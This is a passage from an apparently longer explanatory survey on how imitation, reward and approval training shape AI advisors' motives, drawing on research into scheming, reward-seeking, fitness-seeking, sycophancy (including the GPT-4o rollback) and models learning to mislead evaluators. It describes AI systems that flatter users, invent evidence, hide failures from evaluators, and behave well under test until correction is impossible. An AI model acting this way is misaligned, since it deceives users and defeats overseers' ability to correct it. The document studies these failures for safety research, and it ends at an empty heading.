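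To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, users could ask how likely an event is, assuming the answer has no influence. This is awkward for advice, because people ask for advice in order to act on it. If the shopkeeper hears that her branch has an 80% chance of failing, she may negotiate a lower rent, and the 80% will no longer apply. She could instead ask about each possible rent, but she would have to think of asking about rent herself. Bengio and colleagues accept that asking the system for plans could bring back some of the dangers of goal-directed AI.

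Their paper sets out a research plan, so the case for Scientist AI rests on argument rather than tests of a finished system. In the short term, they planned to fine-tune an existing model to estimate the risk of harm from other AI systems' actions. An early version might therefore check a chatbot's advice rather than replace the chatbot.

### Adding rewards to an imitator

Companies usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI does. To keep a model from drifting too far during this second stage, developers often subtract a penalty from its reward for differing from the imitator. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy under such a penalty is

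$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the imitator gives answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward makes some of the imitator's answers more common and others rarer, but an answer that the imitator would never give still has probability 0.

The table applies this to the shopkeeper's on-the-spot ratings. Each extra rating point multiplies an answer's weight by 1.1 under the strong penalty and by 2 under the weak one.

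| Answer | Rating | Imitator | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warning | 5 | 70% | 62% | 14% |
| Flattering yes | 9 | 25% | 32% | 78% |
| Persuasive push | 8 | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Even with the weak penalty, the model gives only answers that human advisors gave, but now mostly the flattering one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that reward training may work partly by selecting which kind of person the model predicts, possibly a sycophant who wants the rater's approval.

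Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a trained model close to an imitator may give little protection, because the imitator only approximates the people it copies. The usual penalty for moving away from the imitator is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the trained model's answers, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability the trained model gives to answer $y$ and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability the imitator gives it. Suppose a trusted advisor would never recommend a certain fraud, but the imitator recommends it with a probability of one in a thousand. A trained model that recommends it equally often can match the imitator exactly and incur no penalty.

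They expect this problem to be worst in new situations. Their proof concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible program that could have produced the advisor's behaviour and favours the shorter ones. For any program that describes an honest advisor, a slightly longer one describes an advisor who is honest until some new kind of event happens and then does whatever earns the most reward. If the event has never happened, the data fit both programs equally well, so the imitator can't rule out the second.

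If the second program is 20 bits longer, the imitator still gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. A reward-trained model can wait until the new event occurs and then switch to the reward-seeking behaviour, incurring a one-off penalty of roughly 20 bits. More training data helps only very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They used reinforcement learning to train a teacher that talked to a simulated student, and rewarded it according to how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Mixtral served as both the student and the imitator that the teacher had to stay close to. They limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the imitator to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 10 nats, a model can always do something that the imitator would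 do about 1 time in 22,000.

The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1, and silence left room for many more replies. Most of the penalty came at the start, and staying silent after that added very little. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. GPT-3.5 rated the original Mixtral teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version. Making conversations longer without raising the total budget did not make silence less common, and with 20 nats made it more common.

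The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The experiment supports their claim that a reward can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, but it doesn't show that a model would find a catastrophic plan this way. The reward was crude, and a developer reading the conversations would have noticed the silence at once. Flattery would be harder to notice because human advisors flatter people too.

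Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the human advisor and assigns each answer the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it. If three models give an answer 30%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. These probabilities can add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. If one of the models is correct, a system that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the real advisor.

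At the time of the paper, nobody yet knew how to build a practical version. The paper has a theoretical result that requests for help become rare over time, but a client with an unusual problem might still have to wait for a human advisor.

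## The view that feedback does not settle an advisor's goals

Cohen and colleagues found that the same imitation data fit both an honest advisor and one who is honest only until something new happens. A similar ambiguity affects goals under every kind of feedback. Training depends on what an advisor said and how it scored, and many different goals could have led it to say the same things. On this view, knowing the training signal isn't enough to predict what a trained advisor will try to bring about.

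### Three candidates for one job

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Ajeya Cotra compares training to hiring. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth \$1 trillion and must choose an adult to run it. Some applicants are Saints, who want what is best for the child. Others are Sycophants, who want to please the child now or follow instructions to the letter. The rest are Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. The child has no references to check and can judge the applicants only by their behavior.

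Cotra considers three ways to choose, which resemble the main ways of training an advisor. The child could ask for plans and pick the one that makes the most sense, but might hire a Sycophant whose terrible plan sounded good. If the child picked the applicant whose decisions were most like the child's own, the company would be run as an eight-year-old would run it. The child could also give each applicant a trial and keep whoever made the most money, but a Schemer would pass the trial by behaving well until the job was secure.

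One of Cotra's examples of a Sycophant is a financial advisor model that earns approval when its customers make a lot of money. It learns to put them into Ponzi schemes because the returns look so good. If people discovered this later and gave it very low scores, it could become a Saint or learn to hide what it was doing. Cotra thinks it might be hard to tell which had happened.

Her example of a Schemer is a model that is learning to design drugs. A better understanding of physics and chemistry nearly always earns it more approval, so it comes to want that understanding for its own sake, which is harmless at first. Later it learns enough about the world to realise that it is in training and that people would change this motive if they noticed it. From then on it behaves as a Saint would, until nobody can correct it.

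The motive a network develops depends partly on what is easy for it to learn. Cotra gives the example of made-up objects called thneebs, which are all red and all the same shape. When asked to choose between a new object with the same shape and one with the same colour, most people go by shape, while researchers have found that neural networks usually go by colour. The examples support both choices, so neither is an error. However, the maze agents that Brown and Young trained generally went by shape, so it may be hard to predict which feature a network will use without testing it.

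### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that training a model with reward need not make reward its goal. In the common methods he considered, reward is a number used to strengthen the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens its responses to rubbish and bins. If it later learns that someone delivers the reward by pressing a button, it has no habit of trying to get the button pressed. It might even avoid pressing the button itself, because doing so could train it to stop tidying up.

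Turner argued that selecting models for high reward need not produce models whose goal is high reward, since evolution selected people for passing on their genes and most people don't make that their aim. Selection also favours whatever reliably accompanies reward, as running right did for the agent that ignored the coin.

Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument. He had assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model learns about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks it more likely that training could produce a model that wants reward. He still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce one that reliably prefers getting reward to completing its task.

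Other researchers use the term "reward-seeking" more broadly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor watching the model at work. The definition covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other aim. It applies to a model on a particular kind of task, because the same model might reason about graders when it writes programs but rely on habits of pleasing users when it chats.

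A reward-seeking advisor could give excellent advice as long as it expected its graders to reward that. This makes reward-seeking hard to train away. Putting the coin in random places taught the agent to look for the coin, but no similar change separates good behaviour from pleasing the grader because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts what its grader wants will earn high reward in any new training task.

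### How a motive gains influence

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, bring these arguments together. Both work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their model describes an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that affect what it does. A pattern gains influence when training rewards the behaviour it causes. They suggest measuring its influence, roughly, by removing the pattern and seeing how much the AI's choices change:

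$$\text{Influence}(c,x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{-c}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $\pi$ gives the AI's probability of each action, $\pi_{-c}$ gives the probabilities after someone removes pattern $c$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two.

A motive is a pattern that favours actions the AI believes will lead to a particular result. The result may be distant, such as having more paperclips in the long run, or as small as a closing bracket in a line of code. Mallen and Shlegeris use motives to predict behaviour and don't claim that anything inside the network looks like a desire.

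They then draw a causal diagram that runs from the AI's actions in training to the reward, then to the pattern's influence once the AI is in use, and finally to whatever that influence makes possible. To judge how well a motive fits the training, they find the motive's goal on the diagram and ask whether pursuing it would also increase the pattern's influence.

Three kinds of motive fit the feedback as well as possible. Fitness-seekers want influence itself, or something that leads to it almost directly, such as reward. Schemers want something that influence would help them get later. Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

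A motive to bring about a side effect of success can also fit, depending on how the AI pursues it. Suppose a programming model is motivated to make the log files show a high score. Training strengthens this motive if the model gets the high score by making its programs pass their tests, but not if it edits the log files, because editing them doesn't change the reward used in training.

### Two chains for an advisor

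Applied to an advisor, the diagram depends on the feedback. Approval feedback gives the chain

$$\text{answer} \to \text{client's belief} \to \text{rating} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence}$$

and outcome feedback gives

$$\text{answer} \to \text{client's action} \to \text{measured result} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence}$$

The approval chain includes being liked alongside the client's belief, because a client who likes what she hears gives a higher rating. The outcome chain includes a good measured result instead. An advisor can seek reward under either signal, and both chains end with later influence, which could serve some further aim. Being helpful has no fixed place in either chain, because it raises the reward only to the extent that the rating or measurement reflects the client's interests.

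The shopkeeper's three possible answers show how well each goal fits. Suppose an advisor can predict the scores and always gives the answer that best serves its goal. For each goal, the table shows the answer the advisor would choose and that answer's score from the earlier example. The table also includes the panel that judges reasoning before results are known.

| What the advisor seeks | Rating on the spot | Profit after a year | Panel judging the reasoning |
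|---|---|---|---|
| Being helpful | 5 (warning) | 7 (warning) | 8 (warning) |
| Being liked | 9 (flattery) | 2 (flattery) | 3 (flattery) |
| A good measured result | 8 (push) | 9 (push) | 6 (push) |
| Reward itself | 9 (flattery) | 9 (push) | 8 (warning) |
| Later influence | 9 (flattery) | 9 (push) | 8 (warning) |

The goal of being liked fits approval feedback perfectly and outcome feedback very badly. Seeking profit does best under outcome feedback and is only a point short of the top score under approval feedback, because a persuasive push also pleases the client. Being helpful gets the top score only from the panel. Seeking reward or later influence gets the top score under every signal, because an advisor with either goal gives whatever answer scores best.

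This limits what process feedback can do. Mallen and Shlegeris note that keeping results out of the reward weakens the link between achieving them and gaining influence, but does not make scheming less fit. A Schemer facing a panel of careful judges would simply reason carefully. A panel can also encourage the concern for future events that Byrnes expected, because an advisor that wants long-term profit may score very well with judges who favour advice likely to increase that profit.

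The last two goals may be less fit in practice than they look in the table. An advisor can't choose the answer that earns the most reward unless it understands how people score its answers. A Schemer also has to know when someone is watching. If it mistakes a test for a real opportunity to act on its own aim, training may remove that aim or the developer may withdraw the model.

### A bundle of narrow habits

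An advisor could also earn top scores without any goal that applies in every conversation. It might have separate habits of praising business plans, quoting figures when a client sends her accounts, and recommending a lawyer when she mentions a lease. Each habit only has to earn high ratings in the conversations where the advisor uses it. A habit could be a fixed rule or a favourite phrase that the advisor uses without considering the consequences.

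*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a small network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. By Kokotajlo's summary, the network learned to go to that corner and to look for cheese only after getting there. He also describes two ways an AI might combine goals. It might pursue one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest (an if-else compromise), or weigh the goals against each other in every circumstance (a weighted compromise). An advisor with an if-else compromise might tell clients the truth when their figures are disastrous and otherwise say whatever pleases them.

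Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to expect training to produce a more general motive. When training introduces a new kind of task, the AI may know what would score well before it has a habit suited to the task. Reward then strengthens whichever broad motive led it to the right answer. They compare this to the way language models learn general patterns instead of memorising every text. One reader objected that models do memorise some of their training text, and that larger models seem to memorise more.

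The variety of the training probably matters a lot. Mallen and Shlegeris think if developers use only a handful of reward functions, an AI might manage with one motive for each. A chatbot whose advice is always scored by the same reward model could do well with a few habits that the model scores highly. An advisor that must also write programs, search the web and handle a client's accounts would benefit more from a general rule, such as finding out what the grader rewards.

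### What breaks the ties

When several motives fit the feedback equally well, something other than the reward must determine which one the advisor ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris call these other influences implicit priors and loosely compare the process to Bayesian updating. A motive's final chances depend on how likely it was at the start and how much reward its behaviour earned.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work under approval feedback. Before reward training, 90% of an advisor's motivation is to be helpful, 9% is to be liked and 1% is to get reward itself. The answers these motives would lead it to give the shopkeeper are rated 5, 9 and 9, respectively. Each rating point multiplies a motive's weight by 1.5 in light training and by 3 in heavy training.

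| Motive | Before | After light training | After heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being helpful | 90% | 64% | 10% |
| Being liked | 9% | 32% | 81% |
| Reward itself | 1% | 4% | 9% |

Heavy training nearly eliminates the helpful motive, which earns lower ratings. But the motive to be liked stays nine times as strong as reward-seeking, apart from rounding, because the two earn the same ratings, and more training of the same kind would never change that ratio. With light training, the helpful motive is still the strongest even though it earns the lowest score. Mallen and Shlegeris likewise expect real training to often stop well short of the highest-scoring behaviour, partly because models never try some of the tricks that would work.

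They list several priors, which point in different directions:

- Simplicity may favour a single goal that works everywhere, such as reward or long-term power, because a network needs fewer parameters to represent it than to represent many separate habits.
- Speed may favour habits, which need little reasoning. It may also favour seeking reward over scheming, since a Schemer has to work out each time that earning reward serves its real aim.
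- Disuse could turn a Schemer into a reward-seeker. If the Schemer never needs to do anything in training except earn reward, its other tendencies may waste away.
- Text from before reinforcement learning may favour human motives, and a company's written account of how its model should behave may make the intended motive especially prominent.

Another argument is that far more long-term goals lead to scheming than to reward-seeking, so a goal picked at random would probably lead to scheming. A commenter replied that counting goals proves nothing unless we also know which ones neural networks tend to learn. When another reader asked for newer evidence on how much each prior matters, Mallen knew of very little.

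The text an advisor is trained on before reinforcement learning could also affect whose reward it seeks. Anders (2026), in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, notes that people write about an AI as one individual with one name, even though many copies may be running. Early in reinforcement learning, a model might therefore pursue reward for every copy of itself, and training it to have a consistent persona might strengthen this tendency.

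Human advisors often want to help their clients and be liked by them, so for an AI advisor that starts by imitating them, this prior seems to favour those goals over seeking reward. It is much less clear whether this would survive heavy reward training. Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated how likely reward was to be prominent among the goals of a hypothetical AI that could do a research engineer's job. Their estimates were 50%, 5% and 20%.

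### Why the signal still matters

Even if reward-seeking fits every signal, the choice of signal changes how well other motives fit. Switching from ratings to profit lowers the score for seeking to be liked from 9 to 2, and using a careful panel raises the score for being helpful to the maximum. If the priors favour ordinary human motives, these differences could determine what kind of advisor training produces. They matter less if the priors strongly favour general goals such as reward.

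Developers can also make the motive they want fit the reward better, most obviously by making the reward more accurate. Mallen and Shlegeris describe another method, called inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions to match what the reward favours. If clients' ratings reward flattery, the developer could tell the advisor during training to say whatever will please the client. The advisor would then be following instructions when it flattered her, so training would be less likely to weaken its motive to follow them. After training, the developer could ask for honest advice and hope that the advisor still followed instructions.

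Reward may sometimes change what an advisor believes without changing its motive. Mallen and Shlegeris consider an AI that wants to do what its developers intend but gets a low score for refusing to write the expected answers into a program. Training might teach it that the developers wanted the answers written in all along. Similarly, an advisor that wanted to help might learn that clients come to it for encouragement. It would flatter them as much as an advisor that wanted to be liked, but it might stop once someone convinced it that clients wanted the truth.

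### Seeking more than reward

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, Mallen argues that people have paid too much attention to reward, because the reasons for expecting reward-seekers apply equally to other simple goals close to the end of the chain. He distinguishes three main types of fitness-seeker by what they want: a high reward for the whole episode, a high return on the current action, or influence over what the AI does once it is in use.

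The return on an action is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. If an advisor gets one score at the end of a conversation, with no discounting, every message in it has the same return. Training then can't distinguish an advisor that cares about the whole conversation from one that cares only about the return on its current message. MONA favours the second kind because it gives each step its own approval. Mallen thinks such an AI might be safer, since it could hardly seize power in a single action. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because an AI that gained control of the reward could easily reward the earlier actions that had helped it do so.

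An AI that wants influence is harder to detect than one that seeks reward. Developers can look for reward-seekers with what researchers call an honest test, in which they credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something plainly bad. For example, they might truthfully tell an advisor that it will be rewarded highly for recommending the worst lease available. An advisor that cared only about its current reward would recommend that lease, even if it knew that the developers would then retrain it. An advisor that wanted to stay in use would give sensible advice, as would one that wanted to help.

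Repeatedly training against failed tests may therefore produce an advisor that is better at hiding its motive. A company that keeps finding signs of bad motives can release the model anyway, train against those signs, or fall behind its competitors. Mallen worries that competition will push it towards one of the first two options.

He also thinks these motives are becoming less hypothetical. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), current models routinely play down problems and take other unintended actions to score well. It describes this behaviour as somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

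### When a model thinks about its goals

The selection model assumes that training largely determines motives through the behaviour it rewards. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, praised the model but said it left out reflection, which he expects to be one of the main influences on powerful AIs' motives. In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen agreed that this was the most important omission and wrote that reflection and deliberation might even be the dominant cause of AI motives. He compared this to how culture explains much of what people want, beyond what evolution selected for.

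Mallen doubts that fitness-seeking would survive much reflection. Someone who wants only a high score today has little reason to make sure they will want the same thing next year, whereas someone with a long-term aim has a reason to preserve it. An AI with a weak long-term goal and a strong desire for immediate reward may therefore end up favoring the long-term goal as it thinks about what it wants. Wanting "reward" also gives an AI poor guidance in situations far from training, such as having complete control over its own reward.

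Changes like these could spread through shared memory. A chatbot that forgets each conversation has little chance to revise its goals. But if thousands of copies of an advisor can read and add to the same notes, one copy's conclusion about what it should want could affect the advice all the others give, without further training.

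## Whether approval training stops at flattery

Christiano expected an overseer's superficial ratings to produce a lackadaisical agent, not a hostile one. If he was right, training an advisor on clients' ratings should produce flattery and little worse. Critics expect the same training to teach manipulation, because a client's beliefs, moods and choices all affect her ratings. The evidence now ranges from assistants that praise bad poems to a simulated therapist that recommends drugs to the patients most likely to thank it.

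### What raters reward

The failures that Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 were mostly mild. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to have written it. The assistants often gave in when a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer lowered an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%.

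The developers had trained all these assistants on human feedback, so the researchers looked at what such feedback rewards. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data, where a person had picked the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

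Training can turn raters' slight preference for flattery into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. In the usual model of such comparisons, the flattering answer gets $\ln(0.56/0.44) \approx 0.24$ more reward. Under the formula for training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from an imitator, this multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.24/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds rise about elevenfold, and an advisor that used to flatter a quarter of its clients will flatter 79% of them.

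Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They had it score pairs of replies to a user's misconception, one that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the user. It scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were not the people who held the mistaken belief, and a client who does hold it would presumably be harder to persuade with a correction.

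Optimising for this reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 drafts, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During reinforcement learning, some kinds increased and others did not. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't have been the only cause.

### Ratings or imitation

Researchers still disagree about how much ratings contribute to sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy across every saved checkpoint of models whose full training process is public. It concludes that sycophancy arises mainly while models learn to predict text and to copy example answers, before preference training. If so, much of the flattery comes from imitation, which fits the worry that an AI advisor will copy human advisors' faults.

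*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) puts more weight on preferences. It notes that sycophancy often increases after preference training, and explains mathematically how flaws in human feedback can make a model favour agreement over correctness. In tests on several models and datasets, the measured bias in the reward predicted the direction in which the models' behaviour would shift.

The two findings are compatible, since a model can pick up a habit from imitation and ratings can then strengthen it. The evidence on early training is inconsistent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that one team found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but a later attempt to reproduce this with OpenAI's models failed. OpenAI accidentally found out what happens when ratings get more weight in training, which is the practical question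 for developers.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers. In some cases the model's memory of a user also increased sycophancy, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so in general.

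According to OpenAI, the new model went beyond praising users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI had tested the model before release, and most of the results were good. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model in a trial and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

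The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. The update had trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial relied on the same kind of rating, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that learns to please raters will do well on a test of whether they are pleased. Buyers' immediate ratings had likewise failed to reveal the approval-trained shopping chatbot's lies.

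Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It had realised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier.

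OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company said it would change how it collected and used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Measuring approval over a longer period could help if clients come to regret bad advice, but it could also give an advisor a reason to change what clients do between ratings.

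This episode is the best evidence that ratings from real users can make a widely used advisor worse. It doesn't show how much worse, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures for the harm. A comparison of 11 models with people, summarised in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gives some idea of the usual level of flattery. The models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did, and in 48% of cases they supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

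There is less evidence about how such advice affects people. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise models for users' well-being, cites reports of people whose conversations with chatbots drew them into delusions. In these reports, users said they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation instead of offering a mundane explanation. Relatives who read the conversations said users treated ordinary supportive phrases as evidence for their delusions. Such reports can't show how often this happens, or whether the person would have become unwell anyway.

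### Persuading people of wrong answers

Besides flattering people, an advisor could earn approval by convincing them of something false that they had no wish to believe. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training teaches this by training small models on two tasks and having people judge the results.

In the reading task, a model saw a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. In the programming task, a model earned reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because the researchers noticed that people usually check programs with a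 few simple tests.

The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer as correct, and how far training raised their overall approval.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
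|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. With the reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments, the judges' overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The judges made more errors even though they worked at least as hard. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and tested it more.

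Before training, the reading model often revealed its errors by switching from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and it supported them with more convincing invented evidence. In one case it made up statistics about publishing, and the judge wrote that the figures showed the answer was correct. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. One of its programs passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's attempt, yet the judge caught only the earlier model's mistake.

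The human judges took no part in training these models. The models learned to exploit an automatic stand-in for human judgement, and the tricks also worked on real people. The programming result is slightly different from the others because its reward came from running the program rather than from anyone's opinion. It arguably shows the danger of a weak test of results as much as the danger of training for approval.

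Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, rewarding the right answer in the reading task and a pass on every test in the programming task. Accuracy improved, and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than from models trained on approval. The reading model's explanations became unconvincing, since the training didn't reward convincing ones, and judges often said they were unsure. The programmers' confidence became better calibrated. This fairly direct comparison favours checking answers, but that approach works only where answers can be checked.

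One detection method examined a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at spotting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on models that had learned to mislead through ordinary training.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The judges in this experiment had all the material but too little time. Clients usually see only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what approval training rewards when the evaluator cannot see everything the system did.

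In their main example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only a log. The assistant can run the installation normally, which logs any errors, or it can hide them. A silent log might mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator who knew what had happened would rate a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −3 and no attempt 0. If she assigns probability $p$ to a silent log concealing a failure, she rates the log $-3p$. Hiding an error then gets a higher rating than showing it whenever $p$ is below one third, so a trusting evaluator trains the assistant to hide its failures, even though she considers a hidden failure the worst outcome.

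To describe this generally, let $G$ be the true value of what happened and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value the evaluator infers from what she sees. She can err in two directions:

$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

Approval training favours the behaviour with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$. If that behaviour isn't the best, it looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, so its average gap between appearance and reality must be larger. The gap equals $E^{+} - E^{-}$, where $E^{+}$ is how much she overestimates the result and $E^{-}$ is how much she underestimates it. The system can widen the gap by making her overestimate the result more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or by sacrificing real value to stop her underestimating it, which they call overjustification.

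Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next, but instead uses the whole hour to show how much work it was. An advisor might likewise bury a simple recommendation under pages of calculations to reassure a client who needed only a short answer.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that the evaluator judges sensibly given what she believes. Real evaluators are less consistent. Under the theorem's definition, a policy is deceptive if it increases overestimation and earns more approval by doing so, regardless of intent.

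Training can sometimes correct for what the evaluator can't see, if the developer knows how the evaluator interprets missing information. In four small simulated tests, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It is much harder to know exactly what a shopkeeper infers when her advisor leaves something out.

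Lang and colleagues also left out the possibility that an AI describes its own results. They mention a system that manages someone's assets and assures her that they are growing when they aren't. An AI advisor normally describes its own results, since most of what a client learns about its work comes from the advisor itself.

### Competing for an audience

Businesses that compete for customers have an incentive to train models on whatever wins customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between two messages. Training reinforced the message that the majority preferred. In a version called text feedback, the models also learned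 to predict the audience's comments.

This training used the choice a simulated customer made after reading a pitch but before using the product. From the customer's side, that choice is approval feedback, though a company might call the sale an outcome.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns show how often another model, GPT-4o, found false product claims in the sales pitches or disinformation in the other messages.

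| Task | Model | Win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a pitch for a watch case began to include praise for its soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. The audience saw only the competing pitches, so it could not penalise the made-up detail. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts problems in this situation.

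The size of the effect varies a lot. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For Llama, the 14% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the original model. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much more convincing. Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won more often, so success doesn't always require deception.

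El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. False product claims and populist rhetoric increased again. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. What a model learns to say seems to depend a good deal on its audience. This matters more for an advisor that can learn about each client.

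### Learning whom to manipulate

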